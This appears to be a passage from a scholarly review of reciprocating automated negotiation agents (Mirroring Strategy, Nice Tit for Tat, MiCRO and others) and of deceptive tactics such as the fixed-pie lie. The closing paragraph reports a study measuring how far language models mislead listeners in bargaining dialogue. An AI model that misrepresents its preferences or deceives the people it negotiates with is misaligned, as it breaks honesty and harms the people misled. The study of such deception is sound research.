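The algorithm printed in the thesis does not match this description. Let g be the change in the buyer's utility caused by the supplier's move, and s the estimated change in the supplier's own utility. The two versions then give these targets:

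| Version | Buyer's change | Supplier's change |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in the diagonal | s | g |
| Printed formula for concession and selfish moves | −g | −s |
| Printed formula for fortunate and unfortunate moves | g | s |

The versions agree only if the move changes both utilities by the same amount. For the supplier's move from (1, 0.75) to (1, 0.5), g is 1/6 and s is −1/12. Under the printed formula, the buyer therefore gives up 1/6, twice as much as the supplier did. From (0.25, 0), the buyer would propose (0.75, 0), lowering its utility to 3/4.

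The designers almost certainly intended reflection. Tykhonov describes mirroring in the diagonal, and the accompanying figure labels it the mirroring axis. The thesis also argues that every type of move gets a reply of the same type, which holds for all six classes only with reflection. If the supplier made a nice move that raised the buyer's utility by 1/4 and left its own unchanged, a buyer that negated the move would give up 1/4 without aiming to give the supplier anything. The printed algorithm also contains at least one clear misprint, since it defines each change in utility as a difference between two changes.

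It is less clear which version the tested agent used. The printed algorithm treats two groups of moves separately, which would be unnecessary with reflection. Tykhonov also attributes the agent's robustness to its ability to always match moves in its own utility, even if its model is poor. This fits negation, since −g does not depend on the model. But Tykhonov writes that the agent does not concede more than its opponent, and with negation it sometimes would.

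The choice can change the final agreement. Suppose the buyer knows the supplier's weights, and the supplier gives up another quarter of the delivery range each round and accepts any offer that is at least as good for itself as the offer it would make next.

| Supplier's offer | Buyer's reply with reflection | Buyer's reply with negation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0.75) | (0.25, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
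| (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.25) | (0.75, 0) | Accepts |
| (1, 0) | Accepts | – |

With reflection, the buyer and supplier agree on the Nash point, (1, 0), where each gets 2/3. With negation, the buyer gets 1/2 and the supplier gets 3/4.

With reflection, the buyer lowers its demand by as much as it thinks the supplier has lowered its own. Both demands start at 1, so the buyer always asks for about as much as it believes the supplier is asking for. With negation, the buyer concedes in return for whatever it gains, even if the supplier gave up little.

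With reflection, the buyer also rewards concessions that bring it no gain, such as the supplier's move from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.75). It would concede 1/4 in return, as much as the supplier gave up, whereas under the printed formula it would concede nothing. But with reflection, an error in the estimated weights changes the size of the buyer's concessions. Baarslag and colleagues avoided this risk by using only the agent's own utility.

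### Why the last step favours the opponent

Mirroring can produce a target below the Pareto frontier, which leaves room to improve the offer for at least one party. Tykhonov argued that the agent should not lower its own utility any further, because this would invite exploitation, and that it should not lower the opponent's utility either, because many of the agent's replies would then become selfish moves.

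The Mirroring Strategy gives the whole improvement to the opponent. The agent gives up nothing by doing so, and the opponent is more likely to accept. If both parties instead kept the improvement for themselves, each would see the other's improved offer as selfish and respond in kind, making an agreement less likely.

This step also determines how the agent responds to unfortunate moves. Suppose the buyer's last offer was (0.5, 0), worth 5/6 to itself and 1/3 to the supplier. The supplier then moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), which lowers both parties' utilities by 1/12. Mirroring alone would do the same, setting targets of 3/4 for the buyer and 1/4 for the supplier. But the buyer can keep 3/4 and give the supplier as much as 1/2 by offering (0.75, 0). Compared with the buyer's last offer, the buyer loses 1/12 and the supplier gains 1/6, so the agent answers an unfortunate move with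 a concession.

Tykhonov justifies this by arguing that the supplier was probably trying to concede and misjudged what the buyer wanted. Punishing the mistake would discourage further concessions. However, the buyer gives up 1/12 in return for an offer that is worse for itself than the one before. It also has to recognise the mistake. If it believed that the supplier cared most about delivery, it would classify the same move as selfish and raise its demand.

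The agent can also be lenient towards selfish moves. Suppose the supplier goes back from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.75), gaining 1/12 in utility. If the buyer's last offer was (0.5, 0), which is on the frontier, the buyer replies with a selfish move of its own, to (0.25, 0). This raises the buyer's utility by 1/12 and lowers the supplier's by 1/6.

Now suppose the buyer's last offer was (0.25, 0.25), because it still thought the supplier cared most about delivery. This offer is worth 3/4 to the buyer and 1/4 to the supplier. Once the buyer has corrected its model, mirroring raises its own target to 5/6. The best offer for the supplier at that target is again (0.5, 0), which is worth 1/3 to the supplier. Both gain 1/12, so the reply is a fortunate move. Tykhonov considered this reasonable because the buyer's previous offer was based on a mistake. However, an agent that is still wrong about the weights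 cannot make this correction. It will think its last offer was efficient and punish the opponent.

### Results against other agents

Tykhonov compared the strategy with four other agents in five scenarios. The baseline was an agent that made random offers worth at least 0.6 to itself. The other three were ABMP, the Trade-off agent and the Bayesian agent that Hindriks and Tykhonov had tested earlier. The Bayesian agent is the most informative comparison because it uses the same learning algorithm as the Mirroring Strategy but lowers its demand by a fixed amount whether or not the opponent concedes. The table shows how much higher each agent's average utility was than the random agent's.

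| Scenario | Possible offers | ABMP | Trade-off | Bayesian, no mirroring | Mirroring Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand car | 18,750 | 16% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Organising a party | 3,125 | 13% | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Buying services | 810,000 | 14% | 17% | 25% | 38% |
| AMPO versus City | 7,128,000 | 10% | 13% | 14% | 20% |
| Employment contract | 3,125 | 11% | 40% | 44% | 47% |

The Mirroring Strategy came first in four scenarios and second in the car scenario, behind ABMP, which had been developed for that scenario. Most of the large gain in the employment scenario comes from estimating the opponent's preferences rather than from mirroring, since the Bayesian agent gained nearly as much. The two parties in that scenario want the same thing on some issues, so any agent that works out the opponent's preferences has an advantage.

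Measured against the Bayesian agent's own utility, mirroring added about 1% in the car and party scenarios, 2% in the employment scenario, 5% in AMPO versus City and 10% in the services scenario. The last figure is doubtful. Tykhonov also published the average utilities for the services scenario by role:

| Role | Random | Bayesian, no mirroring | Mirroring Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.574 | 0.748 | 0.769 |
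| Agent B | 0.519 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

Averaged over both roles, these utilities put the Bayesian agent 42% above the random agent and the Mirroring Strategy 44% above it, not 25% and 38%. The advantage from mirroring would then be less than 2%.

Tykhonov took the low variation in the Mirroring Strategy's results as a sign that the strategy is hard to exploit. In the services scenario, its utility had a standard deviation of 0.020 in one role and 0.043 in the other, far below the Trade-off agent's 0.103 and 0.134. But the Bayesian agent's results varied almost as little, at 0.023 and 0.044, although it concedes regardless of what its opponent does. The low variation therefore seems to come mainly from the learning algorithm.

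A test against only four opponents can't show much about resistance to exploitation. None of them was designed to take advantage of an agent that reciprocates, and none refused to concede throughout. The Bayesian and Trade-off agents lower their demands even if the other side concedes nothing, so an agent that waits for concessions before making its own will do well against them. The results show that mirroring can profit from such opponents without losing the benefit of the opponent model, but the ranking might change if the field included hardliners or more reciprocating agents, just as the ranking in Axelrod's tournament changed when researchers added strategies.

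The tournament averages also leave out negotiations between two mirroring agents. These could stall like other forms of tit-for-tat, because after the opening offers neither side has a move to match. Tykhonov expected the agent to begin with a concession anyway, but the algorithm does not specify its size. The published tables give the utility of agreements but not how many negotiations failed, which matters because the strategy answers a refusal to concede with another refusal.

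### Negotiating with people

Tykhonov also tested the strategy with 42 people in the party scenario. Each participant negotiated face to face with another person, then with the agent, which had the same preferences as the human opponent. The agent raised average utility by 5%, and the increase was larger in 30% of the sessions. According to Tykhonov, the participants could not exploit the agent.

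The participants had already practiced when they met the agent, which makes its result more impressive. But the second negotiation was also an exchange of offers rather than a conversation, which may have affected the outcome. The party scenario was fairly easy too, because the negotiators' interests were not strongly opposed and people already reached agreements close to the Pareto frontier. Since no other agent negotiated with the participants, the test cannot separate the effect of mirroring from that of the opponent model.

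### Fairness

In the tournament, the strategy's agreements were on average 0.11 to 0.14 from the Kalai-Smorodinsky point and 0.13 to 0.17 from the Nash point, depending on the scenario. The Bayesian agent's distances were 0.12 to 0.14 and 0.13 to 0.18, respectively. Mirroring brought agreements at most 0.03 closer to either point, and it made no difference in the party and employment scenarios.

We might expect mirroring to lead to agreements near the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, because a mirroring agent tries to keep its demand equal to its opponent's. This point gives both parties equal utility if each can get at most 1 and gets nothing without a deal. However, the Bayesian agent's agreements also tended to be closer to this point than to the Nash point, so the tournament provides little evidence that mirroring is the cause.

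### Later agents that classify moves

*Deniz* (Jonker and Aydoğan, 2021) uses the same six classes in an agent that advises people while they bargain. Deniz normally concedes on a schedule based on the expected number of rounds, but it first checks the opponent's recent moves. It counts selfish and unfortunate moves as uncooperative and all others, including silent ones, as cooperative. If the opponent makes one selfish move after a cooperative one, Deniz repeats its last offer. If the next move is also selfish, Deniz concedes, which gives the opponent a chance to cooperate again. It answers in kind only after three uncooperative moves in a row, the last of them selfish.

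After an unfortunate move by the opponent, Deniz compares its ordinary concession with the offer on the estimated Pareto frontier that is worth about as much to the opponent as the opponent's own last offer. It proposes whichever is better for itself, so the opponent's mistake never leads it to give up more than it would have conceded anyway.

Jonker and Aydoğan tested Deniz in a job negotiation with 540 possible offers. Two copies of Deniz agreed after ten rounds on a contract worth 0.68 to the employer and 0.58 to the employee, compared with 0.58 and 0.70 at the Nash point. Deniz reached no agreement against a hardheaded opponent. Deniz knew the opponent's true utility function in these trials, so the trials did not test how well its rules for responding to moves work with estimated preferences. In a separate experiment with people, Deniz obtained significantly higher utility than the participants.

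The classification can also indicate whether an opponent is paying attention. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) had 66 students negotiate with a small humanoid robot over a shared holiday. The robot measured how often participants switched from one class of move to another after it had done so. It kept this ratio, P, between 0.25 and 0.75 and gave its tit-for-tat response a weight of 1 − P². The weight fell from 0.94 for the least responsive participants to 0.44 for the most responsive, as the robot relied more on their facial expressions. Because the participants' preferences were private, the robot needed an opponent model to classify their moves. The experiment compared two ways of reading faces under the same negotiation rules, so it did not test whether classifying moves improved the agreements.

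## The Nice Tit for Tat agent and its competition record

The Mirroring Strategy uses its opponent model to measure concessions, so an error in the model can make it concede too much or too little. Nice Tit for Tat, which Baarslag and colleagues entered in the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, measures concessions in its own utility instead. It uses its Bayesian opponent model only to choose among offers that are equally good for itself and to estimate the Nash point.

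### Four ways to return a concession

An agent can measure a concession by how much utility the opponent gives up or by how much the agent gains. It can then return the same amount by lowering its own utility or by raising the opponent's. Suppose the supplier moves from (1, 0.75) to (1, 0.5), which lowers its utility by 1/12 and raises the buyer's by 1/6. The buyer reciprocates on price, where each step of 0.25 lowers the buyer's utility by 1/12 and raises the supplier's by 1/6.

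| What the buyer measures | How it repays | Amount | Share of the price range it concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's loss | Lowers its own utility | 1/12 | 0.25 |
| Supplier's loss | Raises the supplier's utility | 1/12 | 0.125 |
| Its own gain | Lowers its own utility | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| Its own gain | Raises the supplier's utility | 1/6 | 0.25 |

The same move can therefore earn the supplier between an eighth and half of the price range. Nice Tit for Tat measures its own gain and lowers its own utility because every other combination requires an estimate of the supplier's utility.

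In this example, its way of reciprocating makes the buyer give up the most utility of the four. It also gives nothing in return for concessions that don't benefit it, such as the supplier's move from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.75).

### Aiming at the Nash point

If the opponent's first offer is worth 0 to the agent and the agent's own first offer is worth 1, an agent that gives up exactly as much as it gains will meet the opponent at 1/2. Baarslag and colleagues considered this "far too nice", since many competition scenarios have agreements worth much more than 1/2 to both parties. In the running example, a buyer using this strategy would accept (1, 0.25) for a utility of 1/2, although (1, 0) would give it 2/3.

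Nice Tit for Tat instead estimates the Nash point and measures how far the opponent has come towards it. If the opponent has covered 70% of the distance, the agent also covers 70% of the distance from its own side. When the opponent's first offer is worth 0 to the agent, this gives

demand = 1 − (v/n)(1 − n)

Here v is the agent's utility from the opponent's latest offer, and n is the agent's utility at the Nash point. For every unit of utility it gains, the agent gives up (1 − n)/n, which is 1/2 if n is 2/3 and 1/4 if n is 0.8. The agent gives up as much as it gains only when n is 1/2.

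After the supplier's three usual offers, the buyer is 96% sure that the supplier is price-heavy, so it places the Nash point at (1, 0). The latest offer, (1, 0.5), is worth 1/3 to the buyer, half of the 2/3 it would get at the Nash point. The buyer therefore concedes half the distance from 1 to 2/3, which lowers its target utility to 5/6. Two offers are worth 5/6 to it, (0, 0.25) and (0.5, 0). It expects the supplier to much prefer the one with the higher price, so it proposes (0.5, 0).

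An error in the estimated Nash point changes what the agent demands, even though the agent measures the opponent's progress in its own utility. Suppose the buyer wrongly believes that the supplier is delivery-heavy, with the same weights as the buyer. In the buyer's model, every gain for one party is then an equal loss for the other, and the Nash point is worth 1/2 to each. The table shows how this error affects the buyer if the supplier keeps conceding on delivery.

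| Supplier's offer | Worth to the buyer | Demand if the buyer puts the Nash point at 2/3 | Demand if it puts the Nash point at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.75) | 1/6 | 11/12 | 5/6 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0.25) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2, so it accepts |
| (1, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3, so it accepts | – |

The mistaken buyer concedes twice as fast and may settle for 1/2. The opposite error can prevent a deal. If the supplier is delivery-heavy but the buyer thinks it is price-heavy, the buyer still demands 3/4 when the supplier offers an even split. If the supplier refuses to go below 1/2, they will not reach a deal through matching alone.

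The target is less sensitive to small errors. With the buyer's weights, the Nash point is at (1, 0) for any supplier that puts a weight of at least 1/2 on price. A buyer that considers the two hypotheses equally likely estimates this weight at 1/2, so it has the right target before it learns anything. The estimate leads to a wrong target only if it falls below 1/2, which can happen when the supplier's concessions do not follow the assumed curve.

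The competition version also had several exceptions to strict matching, described in the tournament analysis *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013). It aimed for slightly more than the Nash utility in very cooperative scenarios, and it made larger concessions when there were many possible offers or little time left. If the opponent's new offer was worse for the agent than the one before, the agent assumed this was a mistake and waited for a better one. It therefore held its position after a selfish move, whereas Axelrod's tit-for-tat answers every defection with a defection.

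### When the agent accepts

Nice Tit for Tat accepts any offer that is at least as good for itself as the one it is about to make. Near the deadline, it may also accept an offer that falls short of this. The full rule comes from Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, where it appears in three versions. Once the deadline is close, the agent compares the latest offer with one of the following:

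- the best offer it received in the last stretch of time, where this stretch is as long as the time remaining
- the average offer in that stretch
- the best offer it has received in the whole negotiation.

The opponent's recent offers indicate what it might still propose. Suppose five seconds remain, and in the past five seconds the supplier has alternated between offers worth 0.3 and 0.4 to the buyer. A buyer that uses the recent maximum accepts the next offer worth 0.4. One that uses the recent average accepts anything worth at least 0.35. One that uses the maximum over the whole negotiation refuses 0.4 if it received an offer worth 0.5 earlier.

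Matching therefore determines what the agent proposes but not always what it accepts. If the supplier stops at (1, 0.5), the matching rule keeps the buyer's demand at 5/6. The buyer still accepts 1/3 just before the deadline if it uses the recent maximum as its standard, because nothing in the last few seconds suggests a better offer is coming and the alternative is 0.

### The 2011 competition

Eighteen teams from seven institutes each entered an agent and a scenario in the 2011 competition. In the qualifying round, every agent negotiated with every other agent in all 18 scenarios, once in each role. The organisers ran the whole round three times, for a total of 16,524 negotiations of at most three minutes each. Agents could not carry information from one negotiation to the next. A failed negotiation gave both sides a utility of 0, and in some scenarios agreements lost value over time. Each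 agent's score was its average utility.

Nice Tit for Tat came seventh with a score of 0.686 and so was one of the eight finalists. The best agent that missed the final scored 0.678. The finalists' developers then had two weeks to revise their agents before a final of eight scenarios, each with between 3 and 390,625 possible offers. Baarslag and colleagues later ran the final 30 times to get more reliable scores. The table shows these scores and how well Nice Tit for Tat and the winner, HardHeaded, did against each finalist. The final scores leave out negotiations between two copies of the same agent.

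| Finalist | Final score | Nice Tit for Tat's utility against it | HardHeaded's utility against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.642 | 0.576 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.706 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.836 | 0.913 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.732 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.662 | 0.783 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.629 | 0.674 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | 0.678 | 0.634 | 0.764 |
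| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.578 | 0.669 |

Nice Tit for Tat was seventh again, though the differences between fourth and seventh place were not statistically significant. Its opponents averaged 0.694 against it, slightly more than it scored itself, while HardHeaded's opponents averaged only 0.609.

The agent came second in Grocery and third in Camera, the two scenarios where possible offers were on average furthest from the Pareto frontier. An opponent model tends to help most in such scenarios. The agent came last of the eight finalists in Amsterdam Trip and Car, although Car offers both parties agreements close to their maximum. An agent that always reached the Nash point in Car, playing both roles equally often, would have averaged at least 0.935. HardHeaded averaged 0.958 and Nice Tit for Tat 0.786, so Nice Tit for Tat must often have missed its own target, either by agreeing to less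 or by failing to agree.

### Measuring who concedes to whom

To find out how agents respond to different opponents, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, defined a concession rate:

concession rate = (1 − m)/(1 − f)

Here m is the lowest utility the agent demanded in any of its offers, and f is the utility it would get from the opponent's favourite offer. If m is below f, the rate counts as 1. An agent that never moves from its best offer has a rate of 0, and one that offers the opponent everything has a rate of 1. In the running example, the supplier's favourite offer is worth 0 to the buyer, so a buyer whose lowest offer is (0.5, 0) has a rate of 1 − 5/6, or 1/6. The measure uses offers instead of agreements because a negotiation can fail after one side has conceded a lot.

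Baarslag and colleagues measured the concession rates of 13 strategies, including all seven entrants from the 2010 competition, against two simple opponents. One opponent was a hardliner that repeated its best offer, and the other conceded at a constant rate until the deadline. They ran the tests in two scenarios, with 180 and 576 possible offers, and sorted the strategies into four types.

| Type | Example | Rate against the steady conceder | Rate against the hardliner |
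|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher: concedes only to the conceder | Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Inverter: concedes only to the hardliner | Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Competitor: concedes little to either | Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Conceder: concedes to both | Agent Smith | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Simple Nice Tit for Tat, a variant of relative tit-for-tat, was the only matcher when researchers tested it alongside the entrants from 2010. It was not the agent that reached the 2011 final, but in their paper on the competition agent, Baarslag and colleagues cite this result as evidence that their entry was the only one in the tournament to match its opponents.

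The 2011 analysis applied the same measure to the actual finalist in the eight scenarios of the final. The finalist's concession rate was 0.169 against the steady conceder and 0.876 against the hardliner, so it behaved like an inverter, conceding about five times as much to the opponent that conceded nothing.

The agent's design suggests a reason for these rates. Matching alone never takes it below its Nash utility, so if the Nash point is worth 0.9 to it, it gives up at most 0.1 by matching an opponent that concedes fully. The low rate against the conceder may therefore reflect good agreements more than tough bargaining. A hardliner makes no concessions to match, so the high rate against it most likely comes from the larger concessions the agent makes when time is running out.

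### Why matching did not win

An agent does best by waiting when its opponent concedes regardless of what the agent does. An agent that matches concessions gives ground in return for moves such an opponent would have made anyway. Among the 2011 finalists and several simple benchmark strategies, agents that conceded less to this kind of opponent achieved higher utility, and the concession rate explained 86% of the variation. HardHeaded had the lowest rate of the finalists, at 0.041. The four best agents of 2010 had also conceded little to such an opponent, with rates of 0.20 or less.

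The results of the final partly fit this explanation. IAMhaggler2011 and TheNegotiator conceded almost everything to a hardliner, with concession rates of 0.987 and 1.000. HardHeaded scored 0.077 more than Nice Tit for Tat against IAMhaggler2011 and 0.121 more against TheNegotiator. Nice Tit for Tat did much better against tough opponents. No other finalist scored more against Gahboninho, and only TheNegotiator scored more against HardHeaded.

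However, the actual agent was not especially generous to the steady conceder. Its rate of 0.169 was lower than Gahboninho's 0.219, and Gahboninho came second in the final. Baarslag and colleagues attributed its failure to win to "niceness" in a broader sense, a willingness to adapt to the opponent's demands. Giving in to a stubborn opponent is usually better than no deal, but in a tournament it also raises a rival's score. HardHeaded averaged 0.764 against Nice Tit for Tat, slightly above its overall average.

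Axelrod's tournaments rewarded reciprocity because a program that exploited tit-for-tat lost points in later rounds of the same match. In the 2011 competition, agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so HardHeaded could take a large share without losing points for it later, as long as its opponents eventually conceded.

Axelrod's reciprocators also did well with each other, because two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. Two copies of Nice Tit for Tat averaged only 0.634 each, perhaps because each waited for the other to make a concession it could match. That was lower than the agent's average against other finalists, and ranked fifth among the eight agents when each negotiated with itself. Axelrod had each program play a copy of itself as well as the other entries. If the 2011 final had counted such negotiations, HardHeaded would have dropped to about 0.727 and Gahboninho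 would have won with 0.736. Nice Tit for Tat would have scored about 0.673, still near the bottom.

Nice Tit for Tat looks stronger if teams can choose their agents in response to the rest of the field. Baarslag and colleagues considered all 6,435 ways to fill eight places with the eight finalists, allowing duplicates, and checked whether any participant would benefit from switching to a different agent. The only stable combination was seven copies of Gahboninho and one Nice Tit for Tat. Nice Tit for Tat gets 0.716 against Gahboninho, while another Gahboninho in its place would get 0.713. A Gahboninho participant that switched to Nice Tit for Tat would do worse, because it would get only 0.634 against the existing Nice Tit for Tat, whereas Gahboninho gets 0.728.

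If each participant in turn makes its best switch, 37% of the combinations lead to this one. The other 63% lead to a cycle of combinations in which HardHeaded always scores highest, but at least one participant always benefits from switching. The agent's seventh place is therefore specific to the agents it competed against, much as tit-for-tat's victories were.

### Later reciprocating agents

Deniz, the agent Jonker and Aydoğan designed to advise people, avoids the problem of repaying every concession in full because it mostly concedes on a schedule. When one of its designers played an employee who conceded throughout, Deniz got 0.78 as the employer and the designer got 0.46. When a designer varied between conceding and asking for more, the designer got 0.72 and Deniz got 0.53. These were single negotiations, but they suggest that occasional cooperation can be enough to keep Deniz conceding.

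Jonker and Aydoğan also had 78 students negotiate with Deniz. Deniz averaged 0.69 and the students 0.50. When the students could see a graph of the possible offers and ask for advice, Deniz averaged 0.68 and the students 0.53. The advice came from another copy of Deniz, but the students asked for it only 2.3 times on average, and 29 never did. Business students, who had learned not to give in easily, repeated their offers more often than the other students. Deniz then repeated its own offers more often, and these students were less willing to negotiate with it again. The experiment did not include a version of Deniz without its rules for answering selfish moves, so it does not show how much of Deniz's advantage came from those rules.

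The language-model agent in *ASTRA* takes its idea of reciprocity partly from Nice Tit for Tat but measures concessions differently. It calls a partner generous if the partner's latest offer lowers the partner's own estimated score, and greedy if the offer raises it. It then generates possible offers by maximising

own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score

subject to a cap on its own score. The language model chooses λ each turn, and its choices averaged around 0.3 for generous partners, 0.5 for neutral ones and 0.9 for greedy ones. A generous partner therefore gets more weight in the agent's next offer. The agent conceded an average of 2.3 points to generous partners and almost nothing to greedy or neutral ones.

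In simulated negotiations over camping supplies, with 100 runs per condition, the agent scored 24.31 points per agreement with this method and 20.75 without it. But it also walked away from 16% of negotiations instead of 4%. When the averages include failed negotiations, the advantage shrinks from 3.56 points to 1.10. Against partners instructed to be greedy, the agent walked away 85% of the time and averaged 7.9 points.

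MiCRO, which counts new offers instead of measuring concessions, has the best competition record of these later agents. It came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. Its designer, de Jonge (2022), acknowledged in *MiCRO Agent 2022* that opponents can hardly exploit it, but that it can't exploit weaker opponents either. Nice Tit for Tat shares this weakness. However, two MiCRO agents do not wait for each other, because each makes a new offer whenever it has made no more new offers than the other.

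Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations between three or more parties. The agent now makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many new offers as it has. If it followed the most active opponent instead, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third party gave up nothing. But a party that accepts an offer instead of making one does not raise its count, so if a third party rejects that offer, all three can get stuck. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting accepted offers as concessions too.

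They tested the agent against three past competition winners in three-party negotiations over ten scenarios.

| Agent | Average utility | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may be due to chance, but MiCRO does much better against copies of itself than Nice Tit for Tat does. Three MiCRO agents averaged 0.837 each, and none of them could have gained by switching to one of the other strategies. Three PonPoko agents also had nothing to gain by switching, but they averaged only 0.746. Reciprocity worked less well in a mixed group. When the other two agents were one MiCRO and one PonPoko, a third agent using MiCRO averaged 0.631, the lowest score among the four strategies it could have used.

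## Offers made to mislead or exploit a reciprocating agent

An opponent can also cause a wrong estimate on purpose. If a buyer uses its estimate of the supplier's weights to decide which agreement is fair and how much each concession was worth, the supplier can profit by misleading the buyer about those weights.

### Why a supplier gains from being misread

If the buyer and the supplier in the running example know each other's weights, they can agree on (1, 0), which gives each of them 2/3. Suppose the supplier, which cares more about price, instead persuades the buyer that they both care more about delivery. The buyer then sees no trade that would help both and considers every even split equally fair.

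| Offer | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the supplier, as the buyer believes | True worth to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0.25) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0.75) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The supplier proposes (1, 0.25). The buyer thinks they are splitting the gains evenly, but the supplier gets 3/4, which is 1/12 more than under honest play, and the buyer gets 1/6 less. The honest agreement at (1, 0) now looks like a bad deal for the supplier.

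To create this impression, the supplier can offer (1, 1), (0.75, 1) and (0.5, 1), the same offers that misled the Bayesian buyer when the supplier copied its concessions. They again raise the buyer's estimate of the probability that the supplier is delivery-heavy to 0.96. The supplier loses nothing by making these offers unless the buyer accepts one, and even the last is worth only 1/6 to the buyer.

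The supplier still has to time its real proposal well. If it offers (1, 0.25) in the next round, when the assumed utility is 0.85, the probability drops from 0.96 to 0.08, because the offer would be far too generous for a delivery-heavy supplier. From round 8 on, the assumed utility is 0.60 or less, which is closer to the offer's worth to a delivery-heavy supplier (0.50) than to its true worth (0.75), so the same offer would raise the probability. Until then, the supplier must keep making misleading offers, and the risk that the buyer accepts one grows.

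The deception works on both agents that combine tit-for-tat with Bayesian learning. Nice Tit for Tat would place the Nash point at 1/2 and accept (1, 0.25). The version of the Mirroring Strategy that reflects moves would estimate that the supplier loses 1/6 for each step on delivery, when the true loss is 1/12, so it would concede twice as much in return.

A lie about the reservation value can lead to the same agreement. If the buyer knows the supplier's true weights but falsely believes that another customer has offered the supplier terms worth 1/2, the Nash point moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.25). *Pilot* (2020) describes an agent that won a competition for programs that negotiate with people. When asked what its alternative to a deal is worth, the agent reports 1.5 times the true value.

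### The fixed-pie lie

In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) analysed what they called the "fixed-pie lie", in which a negotiator pretends to have the same priorities as the other side. People often enter a negotiation assuming that the parties' interests are completely opposed, so the lie confirms what they already expect.

In one example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to the man. The woman wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, a fair deal gives him the oranges and one apple, and each gets $20 in value. If she claims to like all the fruit equally, she can take the three apples and leave him the oranges. He gets $15 in value and believes she does too, but her share is worth $30 to her.

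Gratch and colleagues then looked for the best possible lie, meaning the false ranking of the issues that maximises the liar's true utility while the deal still looks efficient and fair to the other party. As in Hindriks and Tykhonov's model, the ranking determines the issues' weights. Nguyen proved that if every issue has the same number of levels, the best lie is to claim the same ranking as the opponent.

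With five issues, there are 14,400 combinations of rankings. Gratch and colleagues found that the lie didn't hurt the liar in any of them. When the parties could divide each issue freely, it helped in every case except those where the rankings really were identical. The victim always received 7.5 of a possible 15 points. If the rankings are exact opposites, two honest parties get 10.5 points each, whereas a liar gets 12.75.

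These results assume that the liar knows the other party's ranking. If it does not, it has to ask, and people expect some information in return. The simplest approach is to ask which of two items the other party prefers and then claim the same preference. This commits the liar early. An agent that claims to love apples and then learns that its opponent dislikes them must either take the apples or admit the lie. In simulations with one to ten questions, the fixed-pie lie did best once the opponent's ranking was fully known, but honesty sometimes did better before then.

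To test whether people would be misled, Gratch and colleagues asked 75 online participants to imagine dividing a basket of fruit. Each participant read a dialogue that ended in the same offer. The dialogues differed only in what the opponent said about its own preferences.

| Opponent's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| False: same preferences as the participant | 88% | 3.73 |
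| True preferences | 58% | 2.81 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 |

The participants trusted the liar about as much as the honest opponent. They judged the offer by what they thought the other side was getting, as an agent does when it aims at an estimated Nash point. However, they could not make a counteroffer or ask questions, which are the easiest ways to catch a liar.

### How the lie fares in longer negotiations

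Nazari and Gratch (2016) looked for the same lie in a large collection of face-to-face negotiations between people in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*. Yoshioka and Fujita (2021) summarise the results in *Effect of Misrepresentation over Human-Agent Repeated Negotiations*. When the parties had different priorities and so could gain from trades, liars earned significantly more than honest negotiators, and 88% of their lies were fixed-pie lies. Their partners did not rate them as less honest. But the ranking liars stated differed from the ranking implied by their offers more than it did for honest people, and an algorithm could try to detect this difference.

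*Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2017) tested the tactic in an agent that negotiated with people. The agent won more points and still seemed fair and honest. When it pushed for more, it gained a lot in the short term but left its opponents dissatisfied.

Yoshioka and Fujita tested whether an agent can keep benefiting from lying about its preferences when it negotiates with the same person three times in a row. Some of their lying agents copied the person's whole ranking, while others claimed only to share the person's favourite item. The lying agents scored higher on average than the honest one, but the differences were not statistically significant. People also suspected the lying agents more. They noticed when an agent refused to share its supposed favourite equally, or asked for items it had claimed not to want.

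### Language models as liars and victims

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by how much further a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it. In a task where two agents bargain over a set of items, eight models that had not been told to deceive scored between 0.11 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bargaining produced the least deception of the study's four tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues attributed this to the models' lack of skill at bargaining, so stronger models might well score higher.

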